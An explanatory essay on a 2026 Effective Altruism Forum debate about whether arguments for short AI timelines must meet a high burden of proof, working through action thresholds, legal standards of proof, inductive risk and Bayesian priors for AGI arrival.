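# Whether arguments for short AI timelines must meet a high burden of proof before anyone acts on them

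## The dispute over evidence for short timelines

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Writers define both terms differently, which explains part of their disagreement about dates. People with "short timelines" think there is a substantial chance that one or the other will arrive within about ten years. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of maybe a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance in under five.

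The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. They have two ways of making decisions, which usually agree. One is to compare options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The other is evidence-based policy, which means choosing measures supported by good studies over those recommended by opinion, intuition or anecdote. The two give the same answer for a well-studied health programme because trials supply the numbers needed to calculate expected value. But nobody can run a trial of a technology that does not exist yet, so the two can give different answers for AI.

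Many people react to forecasts of transformative AI by asking for unusually good arguments. Holden Karnofsky reports in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that he did too. He still thinks this is a reasonable first response, but he ended up disagreeing with it after looking at what drove it. The reaction places a burden of proof on the forecasters, meaning that if they don't support their claim well enough, the other side's position stands. In January 2026, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether this burden exists.

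### What the post objected to

In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a Finnish contributor who writes as fergusq complained that people were giving ever shorter timelines for AGI, many of them without any evidence. In a clarification dated 29 January, fergusq explained that "evidence" had the same meaning as in evidence-based policy. Fergusq did not think peer review was always necessary, but thought results should hold up under wider scrutiny and when researchers repeat the study.

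fergusq first criticized the narrative argument, which presents a chain of events as likely because it makes a coherent story. Such an argument works only if the story's logic matches real causes, and coherence alone is no sign that it does. fergusq's examples were AI 2027, a scenario of the near future with forecasting models attached, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one of the book's parables, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who tries and fails to make gold from lead, along with the alchemist's whole village. Many try anyway. fergusq took the gold to stand for god-like AI, an impossible product, and the king's threat for the bankruptcy that awaits companies that promise it. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, and the king for an AI that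 kills everyone. The misreading illustrates the weakness of narrative arguments, since the same story served two opposite morals. It doesn't settle whether the book also makes ordinary arguments, which the parable may only illustrate.

fergusq next criticised ad hoc predictive models, using the example of a city council deciding whether to build a railway. Politicians who want the line produce an optimistic forecast of costs and passengers, and their opponents produce a pessimistic one. Either side can get the answer it already wanted by adjusting how many people it assumes will switch from cars to trains, and a citizen who knows nothing about traffic modelling cannot find the fault. fergusq argued that the safest policy for such a person is to be strongly sceptical of any model without academic consensus behind it. fergusq did not accuse the AI 2027 forecasters of malice, but said that their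 model rested on hidden assumptions and intuitions, and that made-up numbers are still made up after a model has processed them.

The last complaint was about "evidence mismatch", fergusq's term for using evidence for one claim as if it supported another. In fergusq's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that because AI performs like a bright high-school pupil at some tasks, it will go on to perform at doctoral level in all of them. Another example was the use of a study by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, to predict progress well outside the kind of programming the study covers. The complaint also applied to test scores in general, because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, and a higher score then doesn't show that the model is better at anything else. The forecasting site Metaculus,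 fergusq argued, defines AGI by indicators that a system short of AGI might satisfy, so it is unclear what its forecasters are predicting.

Mismatch is a different kind of defect from the other two. Even a flawless, widely replicated study may be about the wrong thing. fergusq granted later in the thread that the mismatch would remain even if other researchers repeated METR's work and got similar results. So scrutiny and replication would not address everything the post objects to. No standard of study quality will settle whether a result is relevant to AGI, which is a matter of argument.

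### Whether there is a burden to meet

The first critic to reply thought the post failed its own test, since fergusq had asked for academic consensus but cited two blog posts against AI 2027. fergusq answered that AI 2027 is not an academic work, that academics have hardly discussed it, and that the blog posts were there only for readers who wanted the details. fergusq also argued that scientists' not taking up the model suggested they did not find it a solid foundation. That inference is weak, because scientists neglect many things they have never examined, and such neglect doesn't show that the work is bad. fergusq also said that work from outside academia can be valuable, and that an original model may be ad hoc when it first appears and still be good.

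The main exchange began with a commenter who shared some of the post's scepticism and had written before that advocates of short timelines overrate their methods. But the commenter was puzzled about what an argument must do to count as evidence. Critics often object that the arguments for short timelines have not been peer reviewed. The commenter argued that the evidence for peer review is also unimpressive, since projects to reproduce published findings have had poor results. The commenter added that biologists learn about human disease from animals and cell lines that resemble it imperfectly, and people still call what they learn evidence.

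fergusq replied as someone who had reviewed papers. Peer review takes out the most blatantly bad work, and a layperson does well to stick to what has passed it. The real test comes after publication, when other researchers criticise a study or build on it, and nobody should rely on a single study. METR's methodological errors, as fergusq saw them, did not mean that its conclusions were wrong; somebody else should try the study again with better methods.

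Two other participants made similar arguments. One, who had experience of both academia and effective altruism, observed that scientists follow a striking new result with a wave of further studies before anyone calls for drastic measures, and that METR's work had drawn barely any. Another argued that when bad research gets past reviewers, the lesson is to check more. The commenter did not object to checking, but replied that people still treat a field's papers as evidence after failures such as the Alzheimer's research that contained doctored images. The commenter wanted the same treatment for METR's measurements and for scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve with more training data and computing power. The commenter accepted that these might be weak evidence, or that people might draw too much from them, but maintained that they were still evidence.

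In the reply that shaped the rest of the thread, the commenter agreed that the arguments for short timelines have not met a high burden of proof, but denied that any such burden exists. Policy decisions are meant to have good consequences, the commenter argued, and nobody earns "style points" for the quality of the evidence if the consequences are bad. Keeping to the status quo is also a decision with consequences, and without strong evidence it is no more evidence-based than acting. Nor can people wait for rigorous evidence to appear, because studies take money and effort, which somebody has to allocate before the results are in. The commenter made one exception for formal procedures that place the burden on a party, such as a court case or the rules of an agency or legislature, where the burden is whatever the procedure sets.

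This argument shows that inaction also needs justification. But it gives no reason to prefer action on AI, since the same argument could be made for acting on anything else for which evidence is scarce.

fergusq saw the gap and went for it. The status quo in charitable funding is not idleness. Money that does not go to AI goes to some other cause, and the other cause may have good studies behind it. The options are therefore to act on AI without evidence or to act on another problem with evidence, and "doing nothing without evidence" was never on the list. fergusq added that most AI interventions are not tractable, meaning that money spent on them achieves little, and may even do harm. As for the cost of finding out, AI research already had plenty of funding without any help from effective altruists.

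On that last point, the commenter answered that most of the money in AI does not go towards understanding what AI will do to society, and suggested that a law could change this, for example by requiring outside audits of companies that train models above a certain amount of computing power. On opportunity cost, the commenter argued that even if global health has far more rigorous evidence than AI, there may still be no rigorous evidence that it does more good than AI, because the comparison includes the uncertainty on both sides. Somebody might accept everything fergusq said about the quality of the studies and still estimate, all things considered, that AI work has the higher expected value. The commenter thought that if this person funded global health anyway, because AI was off limits, they would be putting style ahead of expected value.

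One illustration compares two shares, one very likely to return between 1% and 2% and the other between 0% and 10%. The first return is much more certain, but few investors would conclude that its expected return must be higher. If every value in each range is equally likely, the averages are 1.5% and 5%. The reasoning is sound given those ranges, but the two sides disagree about where the range for AI comes from. If someone made up the 0% and the 10%, the 5% average is made up too, which is the same objection raised against ad hoc models.

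Anyone who makes the opportunity-cost rejoinder gives up the idea that weak evidence disqualifies a cause before the comparison starts. fergusq argued that if the estimated value of spending money on AI is below the benefit of the alternative, the money should go to the alternative. This test compares expected values, so a cause with poor studies could pass it. fergusq evidently believed that AI would not, and said in the same discussion that uncertainty can be factored into an expected value. The rejoinder also suits some decisions better than others. If a donor has a fixed sum to give, whatever goes to AI is taken from global health. But a parliament considering whether to require audits of AI companies is hardly choosing between audits and clinics, and the alternative to requiring audits may be to do nothing.

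### The quarrel over limited evidence

By this stage both fergusq and the commenter said they weighed studies by their merits, and fergusq claimed to see no remaining disagreement apart from the commenter's odd dislike of the word "scientific". But they still disagreed about what counts as evidence, as their readings of a passage from the International AI Safety Report showed. The report, written by an expert panel, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may have to choose before strong evidence exists. fergusq had quoted the passage in the post as an example of people claiming that evidence is not required. The commenter pointed out that the panel writes of limited and stronger evidence, and never says that evidence is unnecessary. The passage supports fergusq's reading only if "evidence" already means high-quality studies that withstand scrutiny, and anything weaker is not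 evidence at all.

fergusq called this hair-splitting. What mattered was that the panel contemplated decisions on evidence which it admitted would normally be insufficient. To use evidence that fails scrutiny is pseudoscience, fergusq wrote, and benefits estimated from it have an expected value near zero. The commenter answered that a good deal lies between pseudoscience and excellent studies: work of moderate quality, and suggestive early work that other researchers have not had time to examine. When nothing better is at hand, people may reasonably act on that. fergusq replied that a study which withstands scrutiny simply is a high-quality study. Early findings are a good reason to fund more research, since it is useful to learn whether they are true or false, but they should not guide decisions of any other kind. Without a bar, fergusq went on, every claim could bring some "evidence" along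 with it, as creationists do.

The commenter is right about the text of the report. The panel wrote about how much evidence there is, while fergusq's paraphrase implies there is none. On the larger question, neither is as clearly right. "Has not survived scrutiny" covers both studies that critics have discredited and studies that no critic has yet examined, and these deserve different treatment. fergusq argued for grouping them together because most research is bad, judging by how much journals and conferences reject, and because researchers who leave a study alone usually don't take it seriously. That is a fair reason to expect little of an unexamined study, but it justifies giving the study low weight rather than no weight.

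The commenter had mentioned perhaps writing a full post on burdens of proof. *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence* (TFD, 2026), posted on the forum on 8 March, takes up a related theme. It gives advice on how to conduct such disputes but does not develop the case against a burden. TFD thinks the accusation is too vague to be useful, because it can mean that the evidence offered does not lead to the conclusion or that a theoretical argument is mistaken. TFD thinks critics would do better to say which they mean, since otherwise the conversation moves to what counts as evidence and the original claim is forgotten. Much the same happened in the January thread, where participants discussed the word "scientific" at length but said little about when AGI might arrive.

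### An evidence bar and an action threshold

Much of the confusion comes from using "burden of proof" for two different demands. An evidence bar is the minimum quality that each study or argument must reach before it may count in a decision at all. An action threshold is the lowest probability of a claim at which a given action is better than not taking it. The threshold applies after the evidence has been weighed, and it depends on the action, because a minor precaution is worth taking against an unlikely danger and a major one may not be.

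Suppose a town engineer estimates a 5% chance of a serious flood next spring, and nobody has checked the calculation. A council with an evidence bar sets the estimate aside, whatever action it is considering. A council that uses action thresholds compares the estimate with the probability needed to justify each action. Sandbags might be worth buying at 1%, while moving the town to higher ground might not be worth it below 60%, so the unchecked estimate could justify the sandbags but fall far short of justifying the move. This second council would probably also lower the 5% somewhat because nobody has checked it.

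After setting the note aside, the first council still has the estimate of flood risk it held before the engineer wrote. That estimate may justify sandbags if the town stands on a low bank with a history of high water. Similarly, someone who rejects every model and measurement that fergusq distrusts has not shown that short timelines are false or even improbable. How likely they are without that evidence is a separate question, which fergusq addressed only briefly, by calling existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

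fergusq's remarks on pseudoscience describe a bar, as does the flat statement that evidence with too much uncertainty "shouldn't be taken in". But the end of the post describes a sensible threshold, with the evidence required rising with the cost of the action. Finland has a policy called *huoltovarmuus*, under which the state keeps the critical functions of society running through unforeseen crises, and in recent years the policy has grown to include digital threats. fergusq was content for the state to prepare for hypothetical AI threats under this policy, because the work costs little and would matter enormously in a crisis. Only drastic action aimed specifically at AI needed more evidence. Allowing early findings to justify further research, but nothing beyond it, follows the same principle.

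The two views are compatible if the high burden of proof applies only to high-stakes decisions. But if the required evidence already rises with the stakes, a separate burden seems to add only protection against one's own bad judgement. That protection may be worth having. The citizen in the railway story cannot tell a good traffic model from a rigged one, and is probably better off following a rule than trying to weigh the two. This gives certain people a reason to adopt a high burden of proof in certain situations, but it does not show that weak evidence has no bearing on what is true.

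The commenter argued that no cause carries a special burden of proof and that estimates should reflect the quality of the evidence, a more modest position than the slogan about style points suggests. The commenter thought that very uncertain estimates should be lowered, perhaps by a lot, and that it was fair to criticise advocates of AI work for not lowering them. When someone in the thread raised the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, the commenter accepted the point but replied that the uncertain option might still come out ahead after the correction. The commenter also thought that many advocates overestimate how much AI interventions can achieve and overlook the chance that they do harm, which is close to what fergusq had said about tractability. Both wanted more research and supported some regulation of AI, though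 fergusq did not think regulation was an effective use of charitable money.

fergusq allowed that a few rigorous studies provide some "meager evidence", but considered it too little to justify any intervention by effective altruists. The commenter would accept effective altruists' existing spending on AI if its estimated benefit, properly discounted, still exceeded that of global health. This calculation requires a probability for short timelines and a value for at least one thing the money might buy, but neither fergusq nor the commenter gave a figure for either.

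## How probable short timelines must be before an action is worthwhile

Someone who has estimated the probability of short timelines still needs to know whether it is high enough to justify the action they are considering. The 1% and 60% thresholds in the flood example were assumptions, but decision theory provides a way to calculate such thresholds from the harm that being wrong would cause.

### Deriving the threshold

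A government can err by acting when the claim that timelines are short is false, or by failing to act when it is true. Let F be how much worse off people are in the first case than if the government had not acted, and let M be how much worse off they are in the second case than if it had acted. A right choice has a loss of zero, because losses are measured against the better choice in the same circumstances.

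| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F |
| Do not act | M | 0 |

If the claim has probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected loss of pM. Acting is therefore better when

pM > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan for keeping hospitals and power stations running through an AI emergency costs 1 unit whether or not short timelines are true, and prevents 10 units of damage if they are. F, the loss from adopting the plan if short timelines are false, is 1. M, the loss from going without it if they are true, is 9, the damage prevented less the cost of the plan. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose a long halt to the training of all large models costs 4 units and prevents 5. F is 4, M is 1, and the threshold is 80%. Someone who puts short timelines at 25% should support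 the plan, because adopting it has an expected loss of 0.75, compared with 2.25 for going without it. The same person should oppose the halt, because it has an expected loss of 3, compared with 0.25 for going without it.

The probability threshold for acting depends only on how bad failing to act would be relative to a false alarm, so neither mistake needs to be valued in money. If failing to act when timelines are short is nine times as bad as acting when they are not, the threshold is 10%.

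The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found the same reasoning in Plato. Socrates admits that he might be wrong to think inquiry leads to knowledge, but argues that people will be better off for inquiring anyway. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, supplied numbers "for amusement" and calculated that inquiry was rational even with only a one in a thousand chance of success. The same reasoning supports fergusq's exception for research, since a study requires few resources and could be very useful.

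### Standards of proof in court

Courts require different degrees of proof for different decisions. An American prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the plaintiff in an ordinary civil case need only show that the defendant is more likely than not liable. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, says that many legal textbooks explain these standards little or not at all. John Kaplan offered an explanation in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), one of two articles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits with starting this line of work.

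*The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood, 1976) sets out Kaplan's formula, under which a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Di is the harm of convicting an innocent person, and Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Multiplying the top and bottom by Di gives Di/(Di + Dg), which is the threshold above, with wrongful conviction as the false alarm.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Ligertwood suggests this may be what "beyond reasonable doubt" amounts to. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. A British law reform committee came close to that view when it wrote that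 convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. Blackstone's ratio has to refer to how bad each mistake is rather than how often courts make it. A jury that convicts only above 91% will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, because that also depends on who comes to trial and how strong the evidence is.

Civil cases fit the formula fairly well. After a car accident in which both drivers are insured, a mistake does about the same harm either way, so a probability just over one half is enough. A false finding of fraud does the defendant much more harm, so judges want stronger proof. In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian divorce case over alleged adultery, Justice Dixon wrote that the gravity of the consequences must affect whether a court is reasonably satisfied.

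The fit is weaker evidence for Kaplan's account than it looks, because any standard of proof can be matched by some ratio of harms. The formula also leads to some verdicts that no court would accept. Ligertwood imagines a man with a bad record, no job and no family to support, who is on trial for burglary during a spate of burglaries. Under the formula, a jury might decide that convicting him wrongly would do little harm and acquitting him wrongly a great deal, and so convict him on slight evidence. Judges don't let juries reason like this, and the criminal standard stays the same whoever is on trial.

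Kaplan seems to have hesitated over how far to take the idea. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on his article, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, point out that he wanted jurors to know about mandatory minimum sentences, because the sentence affects how bad a mistake would be, but was glad that they often don't hear about a defendant's criminal record, which matters for the same reason. His reasoning is more convincing as an explanation of why a legal system would set a high standard for a whole class of cases than as advice to a jury.

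The notes also point out that a criminal court that lacks proof can decline to punish anyone, whereas in an accident case the damage has already happened, and the plaintiff bears the whole loss if the court refuses compensation. Someone who thinks of restrictions on AI as a punishment will see leaving AI unrestricted as the safe default, even though anyone it went on to hurt would be left to bear the loss, much like the plaintiff.

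### Whether the cost of error belongs in science

fergusq wanted decisions to rest on studies that withstand scrutiny, which assumes that scientists can say when a study is good enough without considering what anyone will do with it. Some philosophers deny this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the fact that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner said it would be interesting to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction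 would follow.

This is the argument from inductive risk, which is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. A strict test for statistical significance produces fewer false positives, which lead to needless regulation, but more false negatives, which leave the public exposed. A bigger study can reduce both, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

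Douglas's best example is a 1978 dioxin study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, in 1990, seven experts disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Counting the borderline growths as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous, and the pathologists knew which way each doubtful classification would push regulators. Hiding the doses from them would not have solved the problem, because they could recognise the heavily dosed rats from other damage to the liver.

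Jeffrey rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought their job was to assign probabilities to them. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children, and the scientist can't learn from the hypothesis which the vaccine is for. So the harm from wrongly accepting the hypothesis depends on what people do with the vaccine.

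Rudner had anticipated something like this, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. His reply shows that the report may be mistaken, but a forecaster can still say "20%" without deciding which actions 20% is high enough to justify. Douglas's pathologists are a harder case for Jeffrey, because their judgement is hidden in the count and the regulators cannot undo it. They could have reported the borderline growths separately, but somebody would still have had to decide which growths were borderline. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that critics have answered some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

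Neither Rudner's nor Jeffrey's position gives much support to a single standard of evidence. Rudner holds that the evidence required depends on how serious a mistake would be, while Jeffrey holds that it makes no sense to ask whether the evidence for a hypothesis is good enough until someone names an action. "AGI within ten years" is like the vaccine claim, since a student choosing a degree and a government considering a ban on training would use it for very different purposes. fergusq's demand that evidence withstand scrutiny is a sensible test of how much to believe a study, but it can't determine how confident the student or the government needs to be before acting.

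However, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that letting social values set scientific standards of evidence invites wishful thinking and weakens the support for conclusions. Fear could distort judgement in a similar way. Someone who thinks it would be terrible to be caught unprepared for AGI may start to mistake weak evidence that AGI is near for strong evidence. A large M is a reason to act at a lower probability, but it does not make short timelines more probable.

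### How much the action would avert

In the formula, M is the loss that the action would avert, which can be much smaller than the whole harm. Suppose an unprepared world would suffer 1,000 units of harm from transformative AI, and acting on a false alarm would lose 10. If the action leaves people better off by only 1% of the harm, after subtracting its own downsides, M is 10 and the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. The other 990 units happen either way, so they cannot count in favour of acting. The easiest mistake is to use all 1,000 as M, which lowers the threshold to 10/1,010, or about 1%, and almost any worry about AI would pass.

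M is the harm prevented minus the cost, so if a programme costs 10 units whether or not the claim is true, and prevents exactly 10 units of harm when it is, M is zero and no probability is high enough to make the programme worthwhile. When the cost is the same in both cases, the threshold probability is simply the cost divided by the harm prevented, which gives 1/10 for the emergency plan and 4/5 for the halt, as before.

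The harm may not happen even if AGI comes early, which reduces M again. If early AGI has a one in five chance of causing those 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 200 units, and an action that reduces it by 1% prevents 2. An advocate of the action therefore has to show that AGI may arrive soon, that its arrival may cause harm, and that the action would prevent enough of that harm to be worthwhile.

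This makes fergusq's doubts about tractability more important than people in the thread took them to be. For any action that achieves little or does harm, M is near zero or negative, and spending money on it would be a mistake even if everyone knew that AGI was coming next year. This argument doesn't depend on how much evidence for short timelines is required. The commenter still believed that some worthwhile opportunities exist. Researchers can also study whether an action works without settling when AGI will arrive. For instance, they could check whether outside auditors find faults that AI companies' own staff have missed.

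Evidence that transformative AI is coming sooner can strengthen the case for quick measures while weakening the case for slow ones. For example, a programme that takes ten years to train safety researchers averts very little harm if transformative AI arrives in three.

F, the loss from a false alarm, can be smaller than it looks. Finland's preparations for keeping critical services running would also be useful in a cyberattack or a storm, so the money would not be wasted if the AI emergency never came. If the preparations are worth their cost without any threat from AI, a false alarm causes no loss, and they are worthwhile however improbable short timelines are. fergusq could support them without agreeing that timelines are short.

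### Where this leaves the two positions

fergusq was right to want more support for drastic action than for general preparedness. A threshold of 80% is a high burden by any standard, and the commenter's view that AI faces no special burden does not remove it. Someone who gives a 50% chance to full automation of AI research within five years would still fall short of it. But the commenter was right that this burden belongs to the action and that the subject of AI does not bring one of its own. If the halt would prevent 40 units of damage instead of 5, its threshold falls from 80% to 10%. So two people who agree completely about timelines may disagree about a halt because one of them expects it to prevent much more harm.

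That sensitivity is also the formula's main weakness, as fergusq noticed. A creationist, fergusq wrote, could cite the existence of life as highly uncertain evidence for a designer and then argue, as in Pascal's wager, that the stakes are high enough to merit action anyway. If F is 1 and someone claims that M is a million, the threshold is about one in a million, and at least some people would give most claims a higher probability than that. The formula can't prevent this because it takes both M and p as given. It gives the same result whether a 25% estimate comes from replicated studies or a hunch. Fergusq's remedy was to lower the uncertain estimates before comparing them, and the formula is only safe to use if people do that.

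People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about F and M. In Douglas's example, too much regulation hurts chemical companies and too little hurts the public, and we can't determine by experiment how to weigh their losses against each other. A halt to AI training would raise the same difficulty. If the alarm were false, the losses would fall on AI companies and everyone who would have benefited from their models, perhaps including patients waiting for a treatment.

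Sometimes nobody can defend any probability. Jeffrey reported that, according to the leading school of statisticians at the time, there are often no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. One of their alternatives was the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the losses above, following the rule means adopting the emergency plan, since 1 is less than 9, and rejecting the halt, since 4 is more than 1. Maximising expected value leads to the same choices at any probability between 10% and 80%. But the minimax rule would lead to the same plan even if the danger had a one in a billion chance of occurring, and Jeffrey called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". Using the rule also still requires an estimate of the losses.

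The formula assumes a single choice between acting and not acting. Jeffrey remarked that a skater who is unsure of the ice can't arrange to fall only part of the way in. Governments can usually act in stages. They can require audits before they consider a halt, with a separate probability threshold for each step, and can often delay a step until they know more.

Rough estimates may be enough for the less demanding steps. If F is 1 and M is somewhere between 4 and 99, the threshold is between 1% and 20%, so a person who puts short timelines at 25% can act without a more precise estimate of M. If M might be as low as 1, the threshold could be as high as 50%, and the same person would need a better estimate of what the action would achieve to know whether to act.

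## How extraordinary the claim is to begin with

fergusq's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence has an exact reading. A claim is extraordinary if it has a very low prior, which is the probability someone gives it before considering the evidence in question. Evidence is extraordinary if it has a very high likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

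Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A prior of 8% means odds of 8/92, or about 0.087. The emergency plan in the earlier example was worthwhile above a probability of 10%, or odds of 10/90, which is about 0.111. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would raise the prior to that threshold. The halt to training had a threshold of 80%, or odds of 4, so reaching it would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 46.

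| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.3 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 111 | about 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 | about 400,000 |

Evidence that turns up 65% of the time when a claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, so someone who starts at 8% needs very little evidence to support the plan, while someone who starts at 0.1% needs a great deal. For comparison, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) that a barely statistically significant randomised trial has a ratio of around 3, and that people regard 100 as decisive.

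The likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply. Four findings with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81, which would raise a prior of 8% to about 88%. Someone who rejected each finding as too weak would stay at 8%. But the ratios multiply only if the findings are independent, and four studies with the same flaw may be worth little more than one.

### Whether this century is exceptional

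In a 2021 essay for Cold Takes, Karnofsky looks for the prior behind the feeling that transformative AI is too wild to expect. He compares this feeling to hearing a founder say their startup will be the next Google. The listener may find no flaw in the business plan, but knows that hardly any startups become Google. He was defending forecasts of more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. By transformative AI, he meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

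He also gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, each century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky thought this treats the present too much like an average century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and if humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive now are among the very earliest. He found it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for its launch. His own estimate was still about a hundred times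 higher, and he accepted that he had a burden to meet. By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% requires a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that even this is too generous. The title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed humanity was passing through its most decisive period. MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. He describes two views on which the present might be the most influential time. On one, humanity can already destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. On the other, it will soon invent a technology, most likely AI, that lets whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history.

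*Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the paper, puts the prior probability that this century is the most influential at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. MacAskill calculated that raising even the higher figure to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, and he doubted that informal arguments about future technology deserve thousands of times the weight of a well-run trial. He also considered how often people might wrongly believe that they live at the most influential time, since the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. If a century that is not the most influential has even a 1% chance of producing such convincing evidence, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000.

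MacAskill compared the belief that we live at the most influential time ever to dealing a shuffled pack of cards and finding them in perfect order. Every order is equally improbable, but a perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, someone who reaches this belief should suspect their own reasoning, since people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technologies such as trains and bicycles. MacAskill also made an argument that doesn't depend on the prior. He thought that someone in 1600 who cared about the distant future would have done better to pass their resources on to us than to spend them, and if influence has been rising, the most influential time is probably still to come.

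This is a strong argument against the claim that we live in the most influential century, but that claim differs from short timelines. Several centuries could have a revolution as large as the industrial one, though only one can be the most influential. Transformative AI could also arrive next year without making this an influential time by MacAskill's definition, if nobody knew how to affect the outcome. His prior does limit which beliefs people can consistently hold together. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 50% chance of making this the most influential century if it does. They must then accept at least a 5% chance that this is the most influential century. If 5% is far too high, they must lower at least one of the two estimates, but the argument doesn't determine which.

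MacAskill admitted that he did not know the right prior and that a different one could greatly change his conclusion. He also thought it plausible that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge of history would justify significant spending on the work that would be best in that case.

### What seventy years without AGI imply

Karnofsky next considered how much time and effort people have already spent on AI without achieving AGI. He relied on *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then co-led. In it, Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task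 as well as a human, at no greater cost.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem when he estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from past sunrises alone. He added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then took the fraction of successes. This method, called the rule of succession, avoids treating something as impossible merely because it has never happened, but it gives absurd results for AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that under this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten.

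Davidson's remedy was to start with a lower chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, this is like having an imaginary record of one success in N attempts. After n real years of failure, the record has one success in N + n attempts, so the chance for the following year is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m years, and subtracting the result from one, gives

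probability of AGI within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1).

By 2026, attempts to build AGI had failed for 70 years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or about 2.6%. With 1/100, it is 10/179, or about 5.6%. The failures reduce the annual chance only modestly, from 1/300 to 1/370 in the first case, because someone who expected AGI to be that difficult would not be surprised by 70 years without it. This method gives a very low probability for the coming decade only for someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

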